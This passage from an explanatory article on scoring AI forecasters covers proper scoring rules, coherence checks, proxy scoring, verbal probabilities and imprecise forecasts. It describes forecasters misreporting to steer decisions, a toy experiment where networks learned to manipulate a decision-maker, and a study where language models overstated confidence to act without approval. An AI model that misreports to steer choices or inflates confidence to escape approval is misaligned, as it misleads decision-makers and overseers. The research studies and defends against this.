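The profit is highest when p = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting the chosen option's chance honestly. An honest report earns q², which grows with q, so the forecaster also gains by steering the company towards the best option. In the example, the honest report earns 0.25 and the misreport earns 0.0625. This payment is the Brier reward plus one point for each success.

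Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that a payment that always secures an honest recommendation can strictly reward the forecaster only for reporting the expected utility of the recommended action, and not for other details such as how variable the result will be. Nothing is lost when the outcome is worth either 1 or 0, because the expected utility is then the probability of getting 1. But if ministers want to know the full range of prices that might follow a repeal, this method would give the forecaster no strict incentive to report it honestly.

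Boeken and colleagues get around the limit with an extra assumption, that the expected utilities of any two options differ by more than a known amount Δ. The forecaster then receives

U(a, y) + Δ × S′(F(Y given a), y),

where a is the option taken, y is the outcome, U is the utility and S′ is a strictly proper score, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Steering the decision-maker to a worse option costs the forecaster more than Δ in utility and can gain at most Δ in accuracy. In the example the options differ by 0.25, so Δ could be 0.2. With S′ equal to 1 minus the Brier score, the honest report earns 0.65 and the misreport 0.41. Exaggerating option A's chance to 0.9 earns 0.62, so the forecaster now has a reason to get that number right.

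It is difficult to know Δ before asking for the forecast. Boeken and colleagues suggest that knowing it in advance may be plausible for high-risk, high-reward choices such as a dangerous operation or a bold marketing campaign. If two options might be almost equally good, Δ and the reward for accuracy both have to be tiny.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues change how the decision is made, without tying the forecaster's pay to the decision-maker's utility. The decision-maker chooses at random, giving every option a known probability above zero, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the option chosen. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question the assistant is unlikely to mark, unless it counts for correspondingly more when they do mark it.

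Suppose the company takes the option that looks better with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Each score is divided by the probability of the option taken, so the forecast for the unlikely option contributes 0.1 × (score / 0.1) to the expected reward, and the probabilities cancel. The expected reward is the same as if the evaluator could observe and score both branches. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecaster earns −0.44 by being honest and −0.53 by misreporting. The forecaster now has a strict incentive to be honest about both options, which none of the utility payments provides.

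Randomising decisions without weighting the scores can still reward a false report. Boeken and colleagues return to the company that takes option B only if the forecasts meet the 0.4 thresholds, and have it choose by coin toss a third of the time. Under the unweighted Brier score, reporting 0.4 for both options still scores better than honest reporting (−0.22 against −0.24). With the weights, honest reporting scores better (−0.44 against −0.47).

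The company must sometimes take an option it believes is worse. Chen and colleagues prove that their guarantee of honesty requires every option to have a nonzero chance. The chance of a bad option can be very small, but the smaller it is, the more weight the evaluator must give that option's score. If the company takes an option 1% of the time, the evaluator must multiply its score by 100. Hudson doubts that people can commit to taking a sufficiently bad action. Randomising is easy for an online shop comparing two page layouts, where it also removes any confounding, but a government is unlikely to choose at random whether to ban exports.

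The evaluator must also know the probabilities. If the decision-maker cannot state them, the evaluator would need an unbiased estimate of the weighted score, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether one exists.

### Removing the reward for easy branches

The expected Brier score is the sum of two terms, (p − q)² and q(1 − q). The misreport in Othman and Sandholm's example improves the score only by lowering the second term, which measures how unpredictable the branch is. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose scoring only the first term, which they call the divergence between the forecast and what it brings about. Lower is better, and a correct forecast has a divergence of zero however hard the branch is to predict.

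The evaluator doesn't know q but can estimate the divergence from repeated cases. If a branch occurred n times and the outcome happened in a share p̂ of them, the estimate for a forecast f is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂) / (n − 1).

The subtraction removes the part of the squared gap between p̂ and f that chance would produce. Suppose the company took option A ten times on a forecast of 0.5 and succeeded six times. The raw squared gap is 0.01, the correction is 0.24 / 9 = 0.027, and the estimate is −0.017. Individual estimates can be negative, but their average over many repetitions is the true divergence. The evaluator combines the branches, weighting each by how often it occurred.

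The formula needs at least two observations per branch, because variation can't be estimated from a single result. More observations make the estimate less noisy but don't make the method any more proper. The observations must also come from repetitions of the same situation, with the same forecast and the same true probabilities. An online shop can collect thousands of these, but a government decides on a particular export ban only once.

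Even with enough data, the divergence does not always give the forecaster a reason to be honest about the branch that never happens. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the honest report and the misreport are both correct for the option that the company takes, so both have a divergence of zero. The forecaster no longer gains by lying, but loses nothing either. If the company also gives every option some chance of being chosen, any false forecast has a positive divergence, and honesty is strictly best.

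### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's remedy uses two or more forecasters and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The rewards always add up to zero. All the forecasters are scored on the same branch, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the company to an easier one, because the others' scores rise too.

The company also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main result, the company believes the most favourable forecast for each option and takes the option that looks best. Suppose one forecaster in Othman and Sandholm's example understates option A at 0.2 while the other honestly reports 0.5. The company still takes option A, and the liar expects to lose to the honest forecaster by (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09. If both say 0.2, the company takes option B and both earn zero. Either forecaster could switch to 0.5, which would make the company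 take option A and let that forecaster win by 0.09, so the joint lie is unstable.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report, the company takes its preferred option and all the forecasters report that option's chances honestly. They have no incentive to lie about the other options, though lying would not always lower their score. Hudson also proves that zero-sum scoring is the only symmetric method with these properties, so forecasters are unlikely to get such incentives by accident.

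The theory assumes that every forecaster knows the real probabilities. The incentive to steer can return when forecasters know different things. Suppose option A has a 0.5 chance and option B a 0.4 chance, but one forecaster mistakenly gives B only 0.1. A better-informed rival who reports honestly earns zero, because the company takes option A and both forecasters gave it 0.5. If the rival can guess the mistake and reports 0.51 for option B, the company takes B. The rival's expected squared error, beyond what chance makes unavoidable, is then 0.11² = 0.012, and the mistaken forecaster's is 0.3² = 0.09. By lying, the rival earns the difference of 0.078 and leaves the company with the worse option, much as the trader did in the solar and wind market.

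### When the problem is absent

These remedies are unnecessary if the forecast cannot affect the condition, because the usual proof then holds. A forecast cannot affect the path of a hurricane, for example, or a decision that officials have already made but not announced. The same is true of most benchmark questions, because governments don't decide whether to lift an export ban based on a model's test answers. An evaluator can also prevent any influence by keeping the forecasts sealed until the condition has resolved. This would work for testing a forecaster on the export ban, but not for advising ministers, who would need to see the forecast before deciding.

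There appears to be no documented case of an AI forecaster exploiting this incentive in a real decision. The closest evidence comes from Hudson's toy experiment, in which small neural networks forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. A simulated decision-maker favoured the actions that looked best, and training accounted for how each forecast would change that choice. The networks learned to manipulate the choice. Their forecasts became more accurate for the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate across all eight. The decision-maker's utility levelled off earlier and lower than with zero-sum training, which prevented the manipulation and removed it from networks that had already learned it.

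Hudson deliberately gave the networks an incentive to steer decisions during training, so the experiment shows that networks can learn to do this, not that existing forecasters do. A model trained only on past questions gets no reward for steering, because its answers cannot change which conditions came true. Hudson suggests that the behaviour could still arise if a model searches for the answer with the best expected score, if developers or customers keep selecting the models with the best records, or if a model trained on past data generalises badly once its forecasts affect decisions. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in language models, which overstated their confidence when the confidence they reported also determined whether they could act without approval.

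If a false forecast led someone to reject an option, the error would be hard to detect from a track record, because the option was never tried. Researchers could detect such errors in the Freeciv simulations used in ForecastBench-Sim. They could let a model's forecasts decide what a civilisation does, then reload the saved game, play out the rejected option and compare the result with the forecast that led to its rejection.

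## Checking forecasts before or without an outcome

A conditional forecast can't be scored against an outcome if its condition never occurs, and a forecast about 2050 can't be scored that way for decades. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the gold standard as giving a model unresolved questions, waiting until they resolve and scoring its answers. Testing on past events is quicker but less trustworthy, because information from after the forecast date can leak into the model's answer. Simulated worlds such as Freeciv supply outcomes quickly, but not about the real world. Without waiting for an outcome, an evaluator can still check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other and how they compare with other forecasters' answers.

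### Coherence

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. In a conditional forecast, the overall probability of the outcome must equal the average of the two branches, weighted by how likely each branch is:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) + P(not X) × P(Y given not X).

For the export ban, this is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. Suppose a model gives the same 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 but answers 0.35 when asked separately whether the price will fall. The evaluator then knows, months before the first deadline, that at least one of the four numbers must be wrong, but not which one. Raising the probability of a repeal to 0.42 would make the numbers consistent, as would raising the "ban stays" forecast from 0.1 to 0.26. Raising the 0.7 alone would not, because even raising it to 1 would bring the total to only 0.28.

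A weaker check works when the answer leaves out the probability of the condition. The overall forecast must lie between the two branch forecasts, so a model that gives a price fall a probability of 0.7 in one branch and 0.1 in the other can't coherently give it an overall probability of 0.05.

The evaluator should ask for each number in a separate conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers can adjust later ones to be consistent with them, and that consistency is then weak evidence of anything beyond the model's ability to do arithmetic.

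### Incoherence as a trader's profit

A difference between 48% on one run and 50% on the next is no reason to reject a forecaster, so an evaluator needs to measure how serious a disagreement is. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure this by treating the forecaster's probabilities as market prices and calculating how much a trader could make from them without risk.

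Suppose a model gives X a probability of 0.5, Y given X a probability of 0.6, and both events together a probability of 0.5. The first two numbers imply 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for both events, so the third is much too high. The trader exploits this as follows:

1. List the possible results. Both events happen, or X happens without Y, or X doesn't happen. In the last case the bet on Y given X is void and pays nothing.
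2. Replace the model's prices with coherent ones: p for X, q for Y given X, and pq for both.
3. Work out the profit on each question, which is the log score of the new price minus the log score of the old one.
4. Choose p and q to make the worst possible total as large as possible. Here, that means making the total the same in all three cases.

The solution is about 0.57 for X, 0.70 for Y given X and 0.40 for both.

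| What happens | Profit on X | Profit on Y given X | Profit on both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.128 | 0.149 | −0.234 | 0.043 |
| X without Y | 0.128 | −0.275 | 0.190 | 0.043 |
| No X | −0.147 | void | 0.190 | 0.043 |

If a is the probability of both events that the first two answers imply, and b is the one the model states, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

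With a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, this gives the 0.043 in the table. The same formula applies to a model that gives probabilities a and b to two wordings of a single question, so this model is as incoherent as one that answers 0.3 to a question and 0.5 to its paraphrase.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit reaches 0.01, roughly the profit from a forecaster who gives one party a 50% chance of winning an election and its only rival 60%. The profit from the model in the example is four times that threshold. The measure is stricter for probabilities near 0 and 1, where a gap between 0.01 and 0.11 yields more than five times the profit of a gap between 0.5 and 0.6.

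### Does coherence track accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024. GPT-4o combined the questions into logically related sets. A model rated candidate combinations for relevance, to avoid questions such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value if Sri Lanka's rice production rises. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, then each answered all the questions in a set separately.

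The table shows the correlation between forecasters' incoherence, measured by the trader's profit, and their Brier scores on the resolved questions. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same with a chain of two conditions | 0.78 | 0.75 |
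| Overall forecast = weighted average of branches | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The multiplication check did very well, but the weighted-average check, the one that gives 0.22 for the export ban, was almost useless. On a second, statistical measure of incoherence, the weighted-average check's correlation rose to 0.77 for the forecasting sites but was still only 0.06 for the news questions. One likely reason is that a model can pass this check perfectly by ignoring the condition and giving the same probability for a price fall in every case. The multiplication check is harder to pass this way. If a model answers 50% to everything, its answers imply a probability of 0.25 that both events happen, but it states 0.5, which gives the trader a profit of 0.069.

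Some of the 0.92 correlation reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. But the forecasters' Brier scores had weaker correlations, of 0.55 and 0.38, with error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for models. The multiplication check therefore tracked forecasting accuracy more closely than the exam did, though Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested too few forecasters to be sure the pattern will hold for later ones.

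The study's models date from 2024, when o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed the multiplication check on 41% of the sets from forecasting sites and 66% of those from news. In summer 2026, the best bots matched Wilson's team of professionals. If such systems rarely fail the check, it will be of little use for comparing them, however well it ranked earlier models.

Correcting the incoherence doesn't reliably make a forecast more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that replaces a model's answer with the trader's coherent price. This made GPT-4o-mini more coherent on whichever check they used for the correction, but did not reliably improve its coherence on other checks or its accuracy. The correction is guaranteed to improve the total score over all the related questions, but most of those questions exist only for the check, and an individual forecast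 can still get worse. In the worked example, if X doesn't happen, the corrected forecast for X scores 0.147 worse than the original. The experiment used the negation, paraphrase and weighted-average checks but not the multiplication check, which offered the most promising correction.

A forecaster who knows nothing can still be coherent. Giving a probability of 0.25 to each of the four combinations of repeal and price fall satisfies every law of probability. A model that gives a price fall a probability of 0.1 if the ban ends and 0.7 if it stays, with 0.2 for a repeal and 0.58 for a price fall overall, has the branches backwards but passes every check. If the numbers in the running example are right, its expected Brier score on the realised branch is 0.474, compared with 0.114 for the honest forecaster and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. An evaluator can use coherence checks to find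 bad forecasts, but passing them doesn't show that a forecast is good. Coherence would also be a risky training target, because a model could learn to pass the checks without learning anything about the world.

### Scoring against other forecasters

In 2021 Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict what another group of capable forecasters will say and are rewarded for how close they come. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, their best guess at its answer will usually be close to their own best estimate of the truth.

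This suits conditional forecasts well because the other group can answer for both branches, so the evaluator can score the 0.7 and the 0.1 whether or not the ban ends. The group can also answer causal questions, which observed outcomes alone often can't settle. A forecaster advising ministers has no reason to steer them towards the more predictable branch, because the ministers' decision doesn't affect the score.

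An AI system's forecast can be scored against other models' forecasts before the outcome is known. In *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, Hege and Kutyniok (2026) score each model against an extremised aggregate of the other models' forecasts, meaning an aggregate pushed away from 50%. Forecasts are usually extremised because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is cautious as a result, so their average is more cautious than their combined evidence warrants.

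The aggregation method that worked consistently well averages the forecasts as logits, where the logit of p is ln(p/(1 − p)), and then extremises the result. Suppose three other models assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 to a price fall. Their logits are 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20, which average 1.15, equivalent to a probability of 0.76. Extremising by multiplying the average logit by 1.5, say, raises the probability to 0.85. The ordinary mean of the three probabilities is 0.73 and the median is 0.70. Hege and Kutyniok found that simple means and medians can perform poorly as the reference.

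With the better method, the proxy scores correlated strongly with Brier scores on resolved questions. The proxy scores predicted a model's future performance almost as well as its past Brier scores did, and were much less noisy over time.

Scoring against a reference forecast is less noisy than scoring against outcomes. Suppose the real chance of a price fall is 0.7, Ana says 0.7 and Ben says 0.5. Ana's Brier score is better by 0.16 if the price falls, and Ben's is better by 0.24 if it doesn't. Ana is the better forecaster, but her expected lead is only 0.04 per question, so it takes many questions to show. If both are scored by their squared distance from a reference forecast of 0.7, she leads by 0.04 on this question alone, before the outcome is known.

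The method fails when the reference is wrong in the same way as the forecaster. If the other models also say 0.5, Ben gets a perfect score and Ana trails by 0.04. In general, if a and b are the two forecasts, q is the real probability and m is the reference, using m in place of the outcome changes the expected gap between the two squared errors by

2(a − b)(q − m).

Over many questions, errors in the reference cancel out if they are unrelated to how the two forecasters differ. They don't cancel if Ben tends to make the same mistakes as the reference, which is a real possibility for models trained on much the same text. The score then rewards the shared mistakes, just as it rewards copying the crowd.

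Forecasters may share mistakes about AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, though some experts dispute that there is a special problem. In summer 2026, these forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. If their 5% had been the reference, a forecaster who said 50% would have had a squared error of 0.20 and one who said 5% would have had none. Their Brier scores against the outcome were 0.25 and 0.90. Extremising would have made the reference less accurate by pushing it closer to zero.

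### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

AIRO, the dashboard of catastrophic risk forecasts, is a natural place to use such checks, since many of its forecasts will not resolve for decades and some of its branches never will. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), it runs weekly. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of the key sources. At the launch in September 2026, the models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The headline figures are the medians of their forecasts for an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population:

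| Period | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

These figures pass the obvious coherence checks. The risk from AI never exceeds the risk from all causes, and neither risk falls as the period gets longer. Both would still be true if every number were divided by ten, so these checks can't show whether the risks are the right size.

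The conditional forecasts can be tested more strictly because they split the future at each model's own median forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September, the median of the four models' median forecasts was a score of 176 on 10 March 2027. Each model considers the two branches equally likely, so its overall forecast must be the average of its two conditional ones. For example, a model that puts the risk by 2030 at 0.47% overall and 0.67% in the faster branch must put it at 0.27% in the slower one.

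An evaluator has to run this test on each model separately, because medians of coherent forecasts may not be coherent. Suppose the four models give risks of 0.4%, 1%, 1% and 3% in the faster branch and 0.4%, 0.2%, 0.2% and 1% in the slower one. The medians are 1% and 0.3%, which average 0.65%, but the median of the four plain forecasts is 0.6%.

The condition will resolve in March even though the catastrophe forecasts won't, which allows another check. If the index score lands in the upper half of a model's range, the model's new plain forecast should be close to its old forecast for the faster branch. Other news will also move the new forecast, so the two will rarely match exactly, but the differences should average out to zero over many conditions. If they don't, the model was wrong about how it would respond to faster progress. The evaluator has to keep running the same model for this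 check, because the dashboard drops old models as new ones overtake them on the index.

Comparing the models with other forecasters is less conclusive, because the result depends on which forecasters are used as the reference. The models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median was 6%, so the other two models must both have given at least 4.5%, and scoring each model against the rest would put Opus 5 last. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of human experts gave 2% when asked a similar question in May and June 2026, so scoring the models against the experts would put Opus 5 first.

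Experts' conditional forecasts offer a rough comparison for the faster branch. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance if AI capabilities progress rapidly by 2030. The expert panel's overall figure for 2100 was 5%. To hold both views consistently, a person could give rapid progress at most a 50% chance, because a higher chance would put the overall risk above 5% even if slower progress carried no risk. AIRO's condition is much narrower than "rapid progress by 2030", so its models' forecasts could be consistent with the experts' and still differ less between branches.

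The Forecasting Research Institute argues for taking the models seriously because of their record on ForecastBench, which it treats as some evidence that AI systems may now be the best forecasters available. That record mostly concerns the near future. Good Judgment points out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved and that these skew towards the shortest time horizons. AIRO's own forecasts of lesser harms may provide more relevant evidence. AIRO also covers human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents at several levels of severity, including 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages. Events at the lower levels are the most likely to happen in time for an evaluator to score the forecasts before 2050.

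## Vague wording and penalties for it

Scoring rules and coherence checks work on numbers, and many written forecasts don't contain any. Before penalising such forecasts, an evaluator has to separate four things that people call vague. Each is shown here as a forecast for the branch in which the export ban ends:

| Kind | Forecast | Brier, price falls | Brier, no fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | There is a 55% chance that the price will fall below $80 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
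| Imprecise | The chance is between 40% and 70% | 0.09 to 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.49 |
| Verbal | The price is likely to fall below $80 | 0.04 to 0.49 | 0.09 to 0.64 |
| Unfalsifiable | The price could face pressure | none | none |

The 55% forecast gives an exact probability. The imprecise forecast gives a range with exact limits, while the verbal forecast doesn't state any limits. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier research which found that people take "likely" to mean anything from 0.3 to 0.8.

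"Could face pressure" is vague about the event. A price can face pressure without falling, and "could" is compatible with any result. Adding a number would not help, because nobody could score "a 70% chance that the price could face pressure" either. Only resolution criteria agreed in advance can fix this. Many published forecasts are vague about both the probability and the event. Lehner and colleagues quote a 2006 forecast by the firm Stratfor that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme would "likely" end with Tehran "backing down". After a negotiated settlement, each side could claim that the other had backed down.

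### What people mean by "likely"

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official and his staff had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and found that they had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

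Kent and a colleague drew up a table that gave each phrase a number. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. The table has no phrase for 15%. In the running example, "otherwise it probably will not" stands for a 10% chance, but a reader who followed the table would take it as 30%, which raises the expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted the table, and it never became an agreed vocabulary. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed usage in intelligence work and found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions.

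Expressing probabilities in words would lose information even if everyone agreed on what the words meant, because there are fewer phrases than probabilities. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured this loss with 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They divided the probability scale into categories that match common ways of expressing uncertainty, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores.

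| Scale | All forecasters, mean loss | Superforecasters, mean loss | Superforecasters, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven categories, US intelligence guidelines of 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two categories, as with "we assess that" | 31.4% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their scores were already close to zero. Moving a 2% forecast to 25% on an event that doesn't happen raises the score from 0.0004 to 0.0625. The medians are less sensitive to such cases but still show a substantial loss on the coarser scales. But rounding ordinary forecasters' most extreme probabilities into seven equal categories improved the median score by 0.5%, which suggests that some of those forecasts were overconfident.

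The forecasters in this study all gave numbers, which the researchers then rounded. The results therefore leave out the kind of misunderstanding that Kent discovered, so using words probably does more harm than the study measured.

### How language models use and read these words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 2026) asked 19 language models to rate eleven expressions of probability from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do, so a reader may take a model's "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the model would assign it.

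The values of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 in the human averages and about 96 for the models, so an evaluator can't calculate one by subtracting the other from 100.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether a model could recover a number from its own wording. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15 and Llama 3 8B by 27.7. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, and four of the models did worse than that. If the original numbers were correct forecasts, an average error of 4.5 points would add at least 0.002 to the expected Brier score, and an error of 15 points at least 0.022. The best models therefore lose little accuracy when interpreting their own phrases, but a person or another model may interpret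 them differently.

The number a model assigns to a phrase can also differ from how often the model is right when it uses the phrase. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models answer exam questions using such phrases, then fitted a value to each phrase that best predicted whether the answer was correct. For GPT-4o on one set of science questions, the fitted value for "very likely" was 0.36, compared with 0.85 in human ratings, and for "almost certain" it was 0.68, compared with 0.92. The value for "likely" was exactly 0, perhaps because the model rarely used it. These values describe an older model's record on one question set and do not show what number the model would assign to each phrase.

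An evaluator should not use such fitted values to score forecasts. If GPT-4o's forecast of a price fall is "very likely" and the evaluator enters 0.36, the evaluator has corrected the model's overconfidence, but a reader who saw only the words would still be misled. A table of what people take each phrase to mean, published beforehand, is better. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training models to use the phrases from such a table that match their confidence. Readers can then interpret a phrase the same way whichever model uses it.

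### Why middling probabilities should not cost extra

A forecast of 55% can sound evasive, and an evaluator may want to reward more decisive answers. Suppose the evaluator negates the Brier score, so that higher is better, and adds a bonus of 0.1 times the distance from 0.5. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, with both above 0.5, the expected reward is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q) + 0.1(p − 0.5).

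The slope of the expected reward in p is −2(p − q) + 0.1, which is zero at p = q + 0.05. A forecaster who believes 0.6 should therefore report 0.65, which raises the expected reward from −0.23 to −0.2275. Below 0.5, the bonus lowers the best report by the same amount, so the 0.7 and 0.1 in the running example become 0.75 and 0.05. A forecaster who believes 0.5 should report 0.45 or 0.55. With a bonus ten times as large, the best report is always 0 or 1, and a forecaster who believes exactly 0.5 can choose either.

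The bonus doesn't make forecasts less vague, since 0.6 is as exact as 0.65. It is also unnecessary, because proper scores already favour forecasters who have good reason to be confident. Finding relevant evidence can improve the expected score and never worsens it, since the forecaster can ignore the evidence.

### Charging for width

When a forecast is about a quantity, an evaluator can penalize imprecision without rewarding dishonesty. Suppose the forecaster gives an 80% interval of $10 to $30 per tonne for the price drop if the ban ends, with a 10% chance of a smaller drop and a 10% chance of a larger one. The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. If the interval leaves out a probability α, the penalty is 2/α times the distance between the outcome and the nearer end. Here α is 0.2, so the multiplier is 10. If the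 price drops by $34, the score is 20 + 10 × 4 = 60.

| Interval | Score if the price drops by $20 | Score if the price drops by $34 |
|---|---|---|
| $15 to $25 | 10 | 100 |
| $10 to $30 | 20 | 60 |
| $0 to $40 | 40 | 40 |

Raising the upper end by $1 adds one point to the penalty, but removes ten points if the drop is larger still. It therefore lowers the expected penalty only while the chance of a larger drop is above 10%. The forecaster does best by setting the upper end where they see a 10% chance of a larger drop, which is what an honest 80% interval requires. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the score is proper.

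This method doesn't work for a range of probabilities such as 40% to 70%. The outcome of a yes/no question is coded 0 or 1, so it never falls inside that range. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.55 expects an interval score of 3.75 for reporting 0.4 to 0.7, but only 1 for reporting 0 to 1. Reporting 0 to 1 gives the best expected score for every belief between 10% and 90%, even though that range is uninformative.

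### Scoring a range of probabilities

A range can still be an honest answer, for example when the forecaster has two good sources that disagree or too little evidence to settle on a number. Statisticians call a belief of this kind an imprecise probability. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) asked whether any score could give people a reason to report such a belief truthfully.

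They began with a generous version of the Brier score, which uses the upper end of the range if the event happens and the lower end if it doesn't. The range 0.4 to 0.7 would score 0.09 or 0.16, but the range 0 to 1 would get a perfect score either way. The obvious remedy is to add a charge for width:

| Forecast | Price falls | No fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 to 0.7, charged its full width | 0.39 | 0.46 |
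| 0.4 to 0.7, charged a tenth of its width | 0.12 | 0.19 |

A forecaster whose belief is the range scores better by reporting 0.55 under the full penalty, whatever the outcome. If the smaller penalty is used instead, a forecaster who believes exactly 0.55 scores better by reporting the range.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that adjusting the charge can't solve the problem. No score for probability ranges is strictly proper if:

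- the score is a single number;
- it changes continuously as the ends of the range move;
- forecasters with exact beliefs maximise their expected score, and nobody rules out a report that scores at least as well as its rival in every case.

In a simplified version of the argument, a forecaster's belief about whether the price will fall is a narrow range of probabilities. Let a be the penalty for reporting that range if the price falls, and b the penalty if it doesn't. Because the score is continuous, some exact forecast also has a penalty of a if the price falls. If the exact forecast's penalty when the price doesn't fall is b or less, the forecaster has no reason to report the range over the exact forecast. If it is more than b, someone who believes the exact forecast has a reason to report the range.

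Dropping the first assumption avoids this problem. Seidenfeld and colleagues score the two ends of the range separately and compare forecasts on the lower end first, using the upper end only to break ties. For the lower end x, the penalty is (1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 + x² if it doesn't. A forecaster who judges each report by its worst expected score over the range 0.4 to 0.7 does best by reporting x = 0.4, and a mirror-image rule for the upper end yields 0.7. The two penalties can't be added together, because someone who knows nothing, and so has a range of 0 to 1, would get a total penalty of 2 for reporting that range but 1.5 for reporting 0.5 for both ends. A rule that considers the upper end only in a tie would be of little use in a benchmark that ranks models by average score.

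Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from the theorem. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version to argue that Jim Joyce can't hold, as he does, both that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth and that they can be sets of probabilities. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, report that others see the impossibility as a natural feature of imprecise belief and have designed scores that trade precision against robustness.

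More recently, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, consider a decision-maker who uses the forecast and prepares for the worst case in its range. Singh and colleagues point out that the resulting score is proper but not strictly proper.

Singh and colleagues create a strict incentive by having the decision-maker choose a decision rule at random. The rule turns the forecast range into a decision, for example by taking its midpoint or its lower end. If the forecaster knows the rule uses the midpoint, 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 lead to the same decision and the same reward. The decision-maker therefore announces only each rule's probability of being used, and draws one after receiving the forecast.

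Suppose the decision-maker picks a point uniformly at random from the reported range and applies the Brier score to it. The forecaster calculates the expected score using the probability at the same relative position in the range they believe. A forecaster who believes 0.4 to 0.7 then gets the best expected score only by reporting both ends accurately, and reporting 0.55 instead would worsen that score by 0.0075. A forecaster who believes exactly 0.55 would worsen their expected score by the same amount if they reported 0.4 to 0.7.

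The method relies on the forecaster using the decision-maker's rule to judge their own prospects, and it isn't obvious that a language model would. Singh and colleagues leave machine-learning applications for future work. For now, an evaluator who wants to know how firm a forecast is can ask for a single probability and a range, and score only the single probability.

### What practical penalties reward

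Suppose a model was asked for a probability and answered only that a price fall is "likely" if the ban ends. The real chance is 0.7, and prices fell after half of all past repeals. The evaluator's treatment of the word makes a large difference:

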